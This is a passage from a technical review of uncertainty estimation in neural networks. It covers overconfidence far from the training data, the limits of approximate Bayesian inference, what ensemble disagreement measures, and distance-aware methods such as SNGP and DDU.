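Other researchers have changed the network itself. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, so later layers receive numbers of limited size however large the input is. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the confidence of networks with layer normalisation does not approach 1 as inputs move further from the training data, because their logits cannot grow without bound. Batch normalisation does not give the same protection, because it bounds the logits of the training set but not those of a distant test input.

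Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on numerical labels. A single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite bound at every input. Without one, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In experiments, small ReLU networks without layer norm continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while the outputs of those with it soon flattened out. The guarantee depends on the training procedure, because no single bound covers every setting of the weights that fits the data equally well.

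But a bounded logit gap can still be large, and a gap of 10 is enough for a confidence of 0.99995. Layer norm means the theorem no longer guarantees high confidence, but it doesn't make the network uncertain.

Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a weighted sum of the squared features, with positive weights, so it grows faster than the others. If this logit were 0.01t² in the running example, it would overtake the leading logit of 0.5t at t = 50 and soon take nearly all the probability. They train the extra class on a separate collection of unfamiliar images so that it also responds nearer to the data. Without the squared term, a network trained to be uncertain on outliers became confident again further from the data.

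Unlimited growth can help a score that measures density instead of confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a paper on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem showing this. As the input grows, the network's features go to infinity, and under mild conditions a probability density fitted to those features tends to zero.

### Does the theorem matter for real inputs?

Hein and colleagues state that their theorem does not directly apply to bounded inputs such as images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so cannot be scaled up indefinitely.

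They tested the mechanism on images anyway. They scaled up uniform noise and found the smallest factor that raised a network's confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then returned the scaled noise to the valid range by setting every value above 1 to 1. At a factor of 8.1, this changes about 88% of the values. On four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. These images are odd but valid, so the problem can also occur within the valid range.

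Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give uniform predictions on noise images and on slightly altered versions chosen to provoke high confidence. For CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. The AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images, which are similar photographs of other classes, barely changed (0.856 before and 0.852 after). The theorem still held for the improved network, which reached 99.9% confidence on noise images scaled up by a median factor of 45.

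In the CIFAR-10 experiment with all ten classes, the Bayesian last layer raised the AUROC against enormously scaled noise from 0.109 to 1.000, but against photographs of scenes only from 0.919 to 0.927. A method can thus correct overconfidence very far from the training data and barely improve the detection of realistic images, or improve that detection without correcting the overconfidence. The theorem is therefore a poor explanation of why networks fail to detect unfamiliar photographs.

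The theorem is more relevant to inputs with no natural ceiling, such as laboratory values, sensor readings and time. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, study networks that predict the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. Only the date moves far from the training data, so they prove a version of the theorem in which some features grow and the rest stay fixed. The fixed features act as part of the constant term in the network's first layer. Ulmer and Cinà had already proved this for a single growing feature. They also state that the feature must affect the logits differently, a condition the newer version leaves implicit. If a later date raised all the logits equally, the gaps between them would not grow.

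Hoffmann and Klein report that predictions can reach the limiting behaviour within a few years of the patient's earlier records, so the problem can arise in practice. They trained on scans from 2005 to 2008 and tested on scans from 2016 onwards. A Bayesian last layer improved the long-term predictions, but the later test sets are small, with 92 observations from 42 people in one and 11 from 11 people in the other.

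### Losing the signal between clusters

An unfamiliar input can also lie between familiar ones. The far-away theorem has no bearing here, but approximate inference can still remove the warning.

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) studied two popular approximations, mean-field variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight an independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances to approximate the posterior. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) had presented Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Foong and colleagues asked whether either method could represent "in-between" uncertainty, meaning low variance at two clusters of data and high variance in the gap between them.

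For ReLU networks with one hidden layer that predict a number, there are simple cases in which neither method can be uncertain in the gap between two clusters of training data while being confident at the clusters. The output is a sum of contributions from the hidden units, and both methods treat the output weights as independent, so the variances of the contributions add up. For fixed first-layer weights, each variance is a constant times the square of a ReLU, which curves upwards or stays flat. A sum of such curves cannot have a hump between two low points. In the exact posterior the weights are correlated, so errors can cancel at the clusters without cancelling in the gap.

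This argument is a complete proof for Monte Carlo dropout that doesn't drop inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.01 everywhere on the line between them. Mean-field inference also randomises the first layer, which weakens the bound. On a line through the origin, the variance at any point closer to the origin than both clusters is at most the sum of the variances at the clusters, or 0.02 here. These limits apply whatever the optimiser or prior.

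To check that the approximations were at fault, the researchers compared them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the matching infinitely wide network, on data in two clusters, one on each side of the origin. The two reference methods agreed closely and gave a much larger variance in the gap between the clusters than at the data. Both approximations were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. The gap's location around the origin contributed to the reference methods' high variance there, because exact inference can also be confident in a gap further out, like the one between 9 and 11 in the previous section.

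The theorem does not apply to deeper networks, but they apparently have the same problem. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous mean and variance function over a bounded region. With ordinary training, however, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small, and adding more layers did not help. When the researchers started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty between the clusters, further training removed it, so the training objective must be at least partly responsible.

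The consequences appeared when models selected their own training data. The dataset describes naval propulsion plants and has 11,934 examples with 14 features each. Each model started with five labelled examples and selected 50 more, one at a time, always taking the one with the highest variance. The table gives the test error for networks with one hidden layer. A model that always predicted the average would score about 1.

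| Inference method | Error, examples chosen by uncertainty | Error, examples chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, infinitely wide network | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Mean-field inference kept selecting examples on the outside of the data and never sampled the clusters nearest the centre. With four hidden layers, its uncertainty was no longer harmful but was still no better than chance (0.31 against 0.32).

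Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because they had already seen approximate methods fail on it, so it can illustrate how the failure works but can't show how common it is. Most of the variation in the data is along one direction, so many examples lie roughly between others. In high-dimensional data such as images, few points literally lie between others, and the researchers consider their results most relevant to problems with few dimensions.

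## What does disagreement within an ensemble measure, and why does it shrink in large models?

Deep ensembles don't use a formula to approximate the posterior, so they avoid the failures of mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout. Whether disagreement between the members measures epistemic uncertainty depends on why separately trained networks differ.

### Where the differences come from

A network with random weights already computes some function before training, and each random start gives a different one. Training pulls these functions together at the training inputs. In 2022, Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out what remains elsewhere. Their theory covers very wide networks that predict a number and train by gradient descent until they fit the data. For such a network,

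*trained output at x = initial output at x + sum over training inputs of weight × (label − initial output there)*

The weights come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one input moves the output at another. Suppose the only training input has label 1 and a weight of 0.1 at some unfamiliar input. If a network starts at −1 on the training input and 0.5 on the unfamiliar one, training raises the first output by 2 and the second by 0.1 × 2, to 0.7. A network that starts at 1 and −0.5 already fits the label, so it stays at −0.5 on the unfamiliar input. After training, both networks fit the label exactly but differ by 1.2 on the unfamiliar input.

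This kind of disagreement is randomness left over from the start of training. It can still signal that an input is unfamiliar, because less of that randomness remains where the training data strongly influence the predictions.

A second source of disagreement is the tangent kernel, which depends on the random initialization in a network of finite width, so members extrapolate differently from the same labels. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the kernel's contribution to the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whereas the contribution of the initial outputs persists however wide the network becomes. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the variance from the initial outputs followed the distance to the data and the variance from the kernel followed the angle, so different inputs look unfamiliar depending on the source.

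### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Disagreement within an ensemble is measured without reference to which hypothesis is right. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that disagreement and epistemic uncertainty are separate quantities, and begins with an example small enough to compute epistemic uncertainty exactly.

In a simple example, the input X is either 0 or 1, and all training data are at X = 0. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X = 0 the labels are fair coin flips independent of J, and at X = 1 the label equals J. The label's entropy is log 2, or 0.693 nats, at both inputs. This uncertainty is entirely aleatoric at X = 0 and entirely epistemic at X = 1, where anyone who knew J would know the label. A million more observations at X = 0 would not reduce the uncertainty at X = 1, because they carry no information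 about J, but one observation at X = 1 would reveal J and remove it.

As a warning signal this is ideal. The epistemic uncertainty is zero at the familiar input and as high as it can be at the unfamiliar one, and familiar data never wear it down. (In D'Angelo and Henning's example of two hypotheses that differ everywhere, familiar data did wear it down.)

Young quotes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, from Kendall and Gal, as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". If "data" means more of the same data, the uncertainty at X = 1 in the example does not meet this definition, yet the mutual information counts all of it as epistemic, so no classification can satisfy both. Young accepts that some data would remove this uncertainty, but points out that reducibility then depends on which data one can collect. More of the same data will remove some epistemic uncertainty,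 and removing the rest requires data from elsewhere.

Researchers often use methods that rely on the strict reading, although Young concedes that few would defend it if asked. They commonly validate an estimator by showing that its epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows, but an estimator that gave the right answer here would fail that check. Likewise, a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more ordinary data would use its whole data-collection budget without reducing that uncertainty.

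The result also holds when the labels are noisy. If the label at X = 1 equals J only 90% of the time, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats, and after k observations at X = 1 it is at most 0.6ᵏ, or about 0.006 when k = 10. But the result requires that training inputs never, or almost never, fall at X = 1. If one in a million does, a dataset of 500,000 still has a 61% chance of containing none, but a much larger dataset would be enough to determine J.

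Young also gives a case in which more data from a familiar region increase disagreement outside it. Two Gaussian-process kernels agree between −3 and 3, where all the data lie, and differ in amplitude outside that range. The variable J indicates which kernel is right. At x = 4, the mutual information between J and the label rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations to 0.0145 with 32. This is consistent with a theorem in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) that extra observations cannot raise the mutual information on average, because the theorem assumes that the labels are independent once the hypothesis is known. In Young's example J identifies only the kernel, and the labels still depend on each other through the unknown function. If the hypothesis included the function itself, as the weights of a network do, the average could not rise.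 The increase therefore comes from defining the hypothesis as the kernel alone, and it is no reason to expect the same increase in ordinary Bayesian neural networks.

Young uses the same result to derive a statistical test of the hypothesis that familiar data are uninformative about J. The test rejects this hypothesis if epistemic uncertainty falls significantly. In ten runs on each of two priors, it always rejected the hypothesis when the data were informative and never when they were uninformative. But the test needs the exact epistemic uncertainty, which is available only when the prior is known.

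### Too little disagreement, or an arbitrary amount

Young's two theorems on ensembles cover opposite kinds of training. In the first, training determines a single best predictor. For example, a network might receive a small dataset as input and have to predict the label at X = 1, after training on a stream of fresh tasks that each have their own hidden bit. The dataset contains no information about the bit, so the prediction with the lowest expected loss gives each label a probability of one half. Every member of an ensemble converges to that prediction, so disagreement goes to zero while the epistemic uncertainty stays the same. If the members were faithful samples from the posterior, half would predict 0.1 and half would predict 0.9.

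Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version of the example, where the true value is 0.368 nats. The estimate from disagreement was 0.231 after 10 training steps and 0.00035 after 30,000. Even the first figure reflected only the networks' random initialization, so it was not a rough estimate of the true value.

The ensemble's total uncertainty is still high. Every member predicts a probability of one half, so the total predictive entropy is 0.693 nats, which would trigger an alarm based on the total. But the split is wrong, because it now counts all of that entropy as aleatoric. The setting also differs from an ordinary deep ensemble. These networks were trained with labels at X = 1 in more than seven million tasks, so they serve as a model of systems that learn from examples in their input. A network trained once on a fixed dataset has no such labels to learn from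 for unfamiliar inputs.

The second theorem covers that case, for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Each weight starts at a random value with standard deviation α. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that the training inputs span, so whatever the random start put in the other directions stays there for good. At a new input x the variance across the ensemble is

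*α² × (length of the part of x outside the span of the training inputs)²*

With a single training input (1, 0), the query (3, 4) has a part of length 4 outside the span, so the variance is 16α², which is 0.16 if α = 0.1 and 16 if α = 1. The query (100, 0) has zero variance, despite being far from the training input, because it lies within the span. In Young's experiment, which used 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 members, the formula matched the measured variance with a median error of 1.9% over starting scales from about 0.03 to 10.

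Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. But the second theorem is less damaging than this suggests for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the prior gives every weight an independent Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the exact posterior variance is the same expression as the ensemble variance, with τ in place of α. The ensemble variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², which can be enormous but is the same at every input, so the ensemble ranks inputs exactly as the posterior does and gets the same AUROC. The error does affect any use that depends on the size of the variance, such as applying a fixed threshold from one model to another.

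### Choosing the randomness on purpose

If the leftover randomness determines the disagreement, one can try to choose that randomness deliberately. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a fixed random network to each member of the ensemble. The rest of the member is trained so that the sum of the two outputs matches the labels. The members therefore agree on the training data, but their random networks can still make them disagree elsewhere.

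In the linear example, this means setting α equal to τ, which makes the ensemble variance equal to the posterior variance. Young reads this line of work as the constructive half of the same theorem, in which members become posterior samples if their starting points are drawn from the prior and training stays anchored to them. Ordinary ensembles satisfy neither condition. The guarantee no longer holds exactly for deep networks. The method also doesn't specify which random functions to use, and a poor prior gives poor uncertainty even when inference is exact, as with the linear and ReLU kernels.

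Kobayashi and colleagues tested a closely related method. The trainable part of every ensemble member started from the same weights, and each member had its own untrained random network. With simple networks trained on MNIST digits, the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing was 0.988, compared with 0.974 for an ordinary ensemble. But with convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers (SVHN) was 0.455, compared with 0.557 for an ordinary ensemble. Random networks of the same kind as the trained one evidently do not suit every dataset.

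### The hole

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that larger networks disagree less on unfamiliar inputs, even though they have more ways to fit the same data. They trained ensembles of 10 networks with two hidden layers, and single networks with Monte Carlo dropout (30 passes, with half the units switched off in each), while varying layer width and the number of training images. For each combination, they averaged the mutual information over test images.

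On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell with more training images, as expected, but it also fell with larger networks. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on little data, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected a peak. This is the "hole" in their paper's title. An ensemble of 10 ResNet-18s, a standard convolutional network, showed part of the same pattern. With fewer than about a thousand training images, adding data increased its epistemic uncertainty. The problem was not visible in the accuracy, since larger networks were somewhat more accurate for a given training set.

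Fellaji and Pennerath then used the mutual information to detect unfamiliar images. For networks trained on MNIST, uncertainty was higher on average for clothing than for digits throughout, though in the ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in the hole and also in the opposite region, where small networks were trained on many images. They had no explanation for the second result. Detection worked well for large networks with plenty of data, the combination most practitioners use.

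The training schedule may partly explain the hole. Each network trained for a fixed number of passes through its data, so a network with few images also received few updates and may have stayed close to its initial weights. That would not explain the effect of network size on MNIST, because the effect also appeared with large training sets.

There is reason to doubt that uncertainty should grow with model size. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows how extra weights can add hypotheses that have different weights but compute the same function. For example, a ReLU unit with input and output weights of 1 can be replaced by two units, one with both weights equal to √0.3 and the other with both equal to √0.7. The function stays the same because the two units contribute 0.3 and 0.7 of the original output. The sum of the squared weights also stays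 the same, so a Gaussian prior favours neither version. The same is true of any other split.

For networks with one hidden layer, Rügamer proved that the posterior over the weights stays spread out along these splits even with unlimited data, while the variance of the predictions vanishes. Experiments with up to 16,384 examples showed the same pattern. Rügamer treats the remaining spread as a form of epistemic uncertainty that the usual measures don't capture. This spread matters for methods that work directly on the weights, but it can't reveal an unfamiliar input, because all these weight settings give the same output for any given input.

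### Why wide networks agree

Redundant weights explain why disagreement need not grow with size. They do not explain why it should shrink. For this, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, offer a theory based on random-feature models, which are networks with random hidden layers where only the last layer learns. If a model has D features and N training examples, with D larger than N, and the features are Gaussian, the variance across an ensemble is

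*Gaussian-process posterior variance at x × constant / (D − N − 1)*

where the constant depends on the training data but not on x. Disagreement then ranks inputs as a Gaussian process would, and shrinks as the model grows. With 1,000 examples, going from 2,000 features to 11,000 cuts it to a tenth, although nobody has learned anything new about the unfamiliar input.

Gaussian features are a special case. With features from ReLU units, the ensemble variance no longer matched the Gaussian process variance, and in a one-dimensional example the two had clearly different shapes. More generally, though, the average prediction of many such models equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide one. The ensemble variance is therefore the expected squared gap between a model's prediction and that of its infinitely wide version. Dern and colleagues conclude that it measures how much the prediction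 would change with more capacity, which is not a standard notion of uncertainty.

In their model the learned weights start at zero, so the members' initial outputs don't differ, and the only remaining source of variance fades with width. An ordinary network starts with random outputs, and according to the formula of Kobayashi and colleagues, the disagreement these cause persists even at infinite width.

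Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes a different mechanism, based on averaging. Suppose two networks give two classes the probabilities (0.99, 0.01), and two others give (0.01, 0.99). The mutual information across all four is 0.637 nats. If we pair each network with one that predicts the opposite and average the predictions within each pair, both pairs predict (0.5, 0.5). All the disagreement is then within the pairs, and none is between them.

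Kirsch treated 24 real networks trained on CIFAR-10 first as 24 separate members, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them fell sharply, and the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers fell modestly. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already an average over many internal parts, so an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles.

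To look for such parts, Kirsch trained a single wide network on MNIST and learned ten masks, each of which keeps some of the weights and still classifies digits well. The ten masked networks disagreed nearly as much as a separately trained ensemble. This is suggestive, but the procedure also rewarded the masks for being different, so some disagreement was bound to appear. The masked networks were also worse than the intact network at detecting images of clothing as unfamiliar when scored by total entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. Kirsch also suggests that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function wherever they start, which is true only if their initial outputs are zero.

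The paper's most useful result for novelty detection may be that lower disagreement does not by itself mean a worse ranking. As Kirsch widened the networks in ordinary 10-member ensembles on MNIST, mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, yet the AUROC for separating digits from clothing improved slightly. But the ranking did fail in the CIFAR-10 hole, so each case needs its own check.

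### Making the members disagree

Fellaji and colleagues attribute the hole in the low-data regime to a lack of variety in the members' default predictions. Their remedy, the conflictual loss, biases each network towards a different class, so a problem with ten classes uses ten networks. For every real training example, each network also trains on a copy of the image labelled with its assigned class, weighted at one twentieth of the real example. This bias makes the networks disagree when there is little data, but the real labels outweigh it as the data grows.

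The researchers held that, under a sound measure, average epistemic uncertainty should fall when the training set grows and rise when the network grows. They counted how often each happened. The AUROCs in the table are averages over all sizes of network and training set.

| Training data | Method | More data lowered it | Larger network raised it | AUROC, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary ensemble | 100% | 0% | 0.883 |
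| MNIST | Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 96% | 0.862 |
| SVHN | Ordinary ensemble | 88% | 17% | 0.772 |
| SVHN | Conflictual ensemble | 97% | 98% | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ensemble | 42% | 15% | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conflictual ensemble | 98% | 100% | 0.742 |

The loss restored both trends almost completely without reducing accuracy, but it clearly improved detection only on CIFAR-10. How well a method follows the two principles evidently doesn't determine how well it recognises unfamiliar images. On SVHN, the best detector was Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing, a technique that pulls every prediction slightly towards uniform. It reached 0.851, even though its uncertainty never rose with network size and fell with more data only 55% of the time.

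The conflictual loss also leaves some disagreement on familiar inputs, however much training data there is. Given an unambiguous image and unlimited data, a network whose favourite class is wrong minimises its loss by giving the true class a probability of 1/1.05, or 0.952, and its favourite the other 0.048. Across ten such networks, the mutual information is about 0.1 nats. This part of the score comes from deliberately giving the networks different favourites, so it does not measure uncertainty that the data leave unresolved.

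### Would one larger network do as well?

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether disagreement contributes anything under shift that a single network lacks. If disagreement responds to unfamiliarity itself, it should be higher for shifted images than for unshifted images on which the members are individually just as unsure.

Researchers tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members, on newly collected, differently sourced and artificially corrupted images. Raw disagreement was higher on these shifted images than on the original test images. But when they compared images with the same average single-network uncertainty, the difference shrank to a few percentage points or was no longer statistically significant. Exact Bayesian inference in a simpler model still gave higher variance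 on shifted data after the equivalent adjustment, so the problem seems to come from using ensembles as an approximation to it.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one network of the same depth and four times the width. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly equal error scores overall, and they improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar test images and about 0.77 on a shifted set. Ensembles lost as much accuracy under shift as single networks with the same accuracy on familiar data. The same was true of Monte Carlo dropout and of ensembles that mixed architectures.

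These tests provide evidence only about covariate shift, because all the shifted images belonged to classes that the networks knew. A new class might produce disagreement that single-network uncertainty does not predict. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a given network, and note that training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

Later work mostly supports them. Dern and colleagues proved that, for random-feature models that fit their data exactly, an infinite ensemble and a single infinitely wide model make the same predictions on every input, familiar or not. On a small housing dataset, ensembles of neural networks had nearly the same error as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

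*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines ensembles of networks that process data on graphs, such as readings from connected traffic sensors. The members ended up with different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed under covariate shift, even though their errors grew, and the ensemble improved on a single network's log loss by less than 3%. On the traffic data, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty had a better log loss, so more disagreement among the members would have been useful.

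Disagreement declines more slowly in language models. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that it falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent between 0.08 and 0.20. Ten times the parameters would therefore reduce disagreement by 17% to 37%. The paper treats disagreement as the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and separates it from an invisible part, the loss from limited knowledge that disagreement doesn't reveal. The invisible part shrinks faster, so disagreement captures a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty in larger language models, even as it falls.

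## Can a single network be built so that its uncertainty follows distance from the data?

The members of an ensemble can agree on an unfamiliar input, whereas a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel becomes uncertain far from its data. However, the distance between raw images is a poor measure of how similar their content is. Several research groups have therefore trained a single network to turn images into features and measured the distance between those features. This works only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs features that are far from those of the training data.

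### Feature collapse

Suppose a network learns to tell tomatoes from limes. Colour alone separates the training photographs, so the network may learn a single feature that is 0 for green and 1 for red. A red fire engine then gets a 1, just like a ripe tomato. This mapping of different inputs to the same features is called feature collapse. No output layer can give the fire engine a higher uncertainty than the tomato, because it receives the same number for both. An ensemble would not help if all its members relied on colour.

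Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process can make the problem worse if the network and the Gaussian process train together, a method called deep kernel learning. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) traced this to the training objective. Once the model fits the labels, the remaining term to minimise is the logarithm of the determinant of K + σ²I, the matrix from the Gaussian-process variance formula. For two training inputs with kernel value r and noise variance 0.1, the determinant is 1.1² − r². It equals 1.21 if their features are far apart and 0.21 if they coincide, so moving the features together lowers the objective. The determinant involves only training inputs, so the collapse of unfamiliar inputs is a side effect.

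In a two-dimensional example with two round clusters of data, an unconstrained network mapped the plane onto a line and put a point from an empty region in the same place as one class.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

The usual remedy is to require that distances between features stay within fixed multiples of distances between inputs. If h(x) stands for the features of x, the condition is

*L₁ × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ × distance(x, x′)*

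for all pairs of inputs, with L₁ greater than zero. With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, two inputs 10 units apart must have features between 5 and 20 units apart. The lower bound prevents feature collapse: the fire engine and the tomato are different images, so they can't share a feature. The upper bound keeps a tiny change, such as sensor noise, from throwing a familiar image far from its class, which would cause false alarms and hurt generalisation.

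An early method called DUQ, from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), penalized the network's gradients to encourage its uncertainty to follow distance from the data. The penalty slowed training to 103 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 21 for an ordinary network and 105 for an ensemble of five.

Most later methods use residual networks with spectral normalisation. A residual block outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. The corrections are then too small to cancel that distance, and the block multiplies it by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by estimating how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector and shrinking the weights if the stretch is too large.

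These bounds multiply from block to block. With α = 0.5 and 12 blocks, L₁ is about 0.0002 and L₂ about 130, so the guarantee permits near-collapse. If α can reach 1, the lower bound disappears, because the correction g(x) = −x would erase the input. Practitioners often set the limit above 1, and Hofman and colleagues used 6 in their 2026 benchmark. Other layers also stretch distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalisation in trained networks did so by factors of up to about 12. The theorem explains why the technique might help, but it does not cover many of the networks that people train.

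The experimental evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint. One form of deep kernel learning separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.959 with a constrained network and 0.498 with an unconstrained one. But the unconstrained network also had a different architecture, VGG-19, which has no residual connections. A second form of deep kernel learning reached 0.876 with VGG-19.

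### A Gaussian process on top of the network

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a decision-theoretic reason for uncertainty to follow distance. Training data contain no information about the labels of inputs outside their domain. If one prepares for the worst possible labels there, the best prediction gives every class equal probability. A model should therefore use what it learned inside the domain and move towards equal probabilities outside it, which requires a measure of an input's distance from the training data. This argument supports caution far from the data but doesn't show that the model's predictions there are wrong.

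Their method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), works as follows:

1. Training proceeds as usual, except that spectral normalisation follows every update of the weights.
2. The output layer turns the features into 1,024 cosine values, using random weights that never change. Products of these values approximate a squared-exponential kernel, so a linear layer on top of them approximates a Gaussian process.
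3. During the last pass through the training data, a Laplace approximation gives the weights of that linear layer a Gaussian posterior. Each training image narrows the posterior in the directions of its own cosine values.
4. For a new image, the model computes a mean and a variance for each logit and averages the softmax probabilities over them. A large variance pulls the probabilities towards equality.

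In 2020, Liu and colleagues scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure related to AUROC on which 1 is also perfect. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar, SNGP scored 0.990, an ensemble of ten networks 0.964 and an ordinary network 0.781. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image and the ensemble took 38. Spectral normalisation alone scored 0.974 and the Gaussian-process layer alone 0.976, so either part gave most of the gain by itself. Combining the two parts helped more in a test on a chatbot's language model, which had to recognise requests outside the 150 kinds that the chatbot served. AUROC was 0.897 for the ordinary network, 0.922 and 0.941 with one part each, and 0.969 with both.

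However, the cosine approximation leaves a linear model with 1,024 weights per class, and enough data will determine all of them. The variance then shrinks everywhere, including where there are no data, just as two exact observations determined a straight line at every input. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. SNGP's uncertainty was very high in the gap with 1,000 training points, but with a million it looked the same there as on the data.

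Their own method, DUE, keeps the full kernel and summarises the data with a small set of learned "inducing points". In the same test, its uncertainty in the gap was similar for both training set sizes. On CIFAR-10, ten inducing points were enough, and the model was only 3% slower than an ordinary network.

Both methods also leave out uncertainty about the learned features. Gillis and Trappenberg rate SNGP as one of the strongest single-model methods but note that it misses the uncertainty between separate solutions, which an ensemble samples. A single network can't show whether another training run would have produced features that represent the new input differently.

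### Fitting a density to the features

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers were needed. Their method (DDU) trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, one more pass through the data fits a Gaussian to each class, using the mean and covariance of its features. The weighted sum of these Gaussians is a density over features. DDU treats a new input as unfamiliar if its density is low. If the density is high, the entropy of the softmax probabilities shows whether the input is ambiguous.

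Suppose there is one feature and two equally common classes, centred at 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The density is about 0.2 at either centre. An input at 20 is far over on the second class's side, so a softmax layer would give that class a probability close to 1, but the density there is about 4 × 10⁻²³.

Mukhoti and colleagues use this density as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty because adding an unfamiliar input to the training set raises the density around it, just as new data should lower epistemic uncertainty there. The density does not strictly measure uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, since the method keeps only one hypothesis.

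Separating unfamiliarity from ambiguity clearly helped when the method chose its own training data. The pool contained 1,000 clean handwritten digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. The network reached 70% accuracy after 240 labelled examples when it chose digits with the lowest density. It peaked at about 50% when it chose those with the highest softmax entropy, because it kept selecting ambiguous digits. SNGP and DUQ also did much worse than DDU.

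In the final version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues report that DDU told CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.972 for an ensemble of five using mutual information. On ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs that are very hard for ordinary classifiers to detect, DDU with a ResNet-50 scored 0.713, an ensemble of three 0.624 and softmax entropy 0.514. With a VGG-16, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation, DDU fell to 0.543 and did worse than the ensemble. They take this as support for constraining the features, but acknowledge that residual connections may contribute a good deal even without the normalisation.

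### Error bounds for spline networks

A more recent approach computes how wrong the network could be without using probability. *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2025) does this for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, in which each connection applies its own learned curve. The curve is a spline, made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The paper's method, DAREK, places the knots at training inputs.

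The simplest spline is a straight line between two knots. Suppose the true function passes through the line at knots a and b, and its second derivative never exceeds M in size. The error of the line at x is then at most

*(M / 2) × |x − a| × |x − b|*

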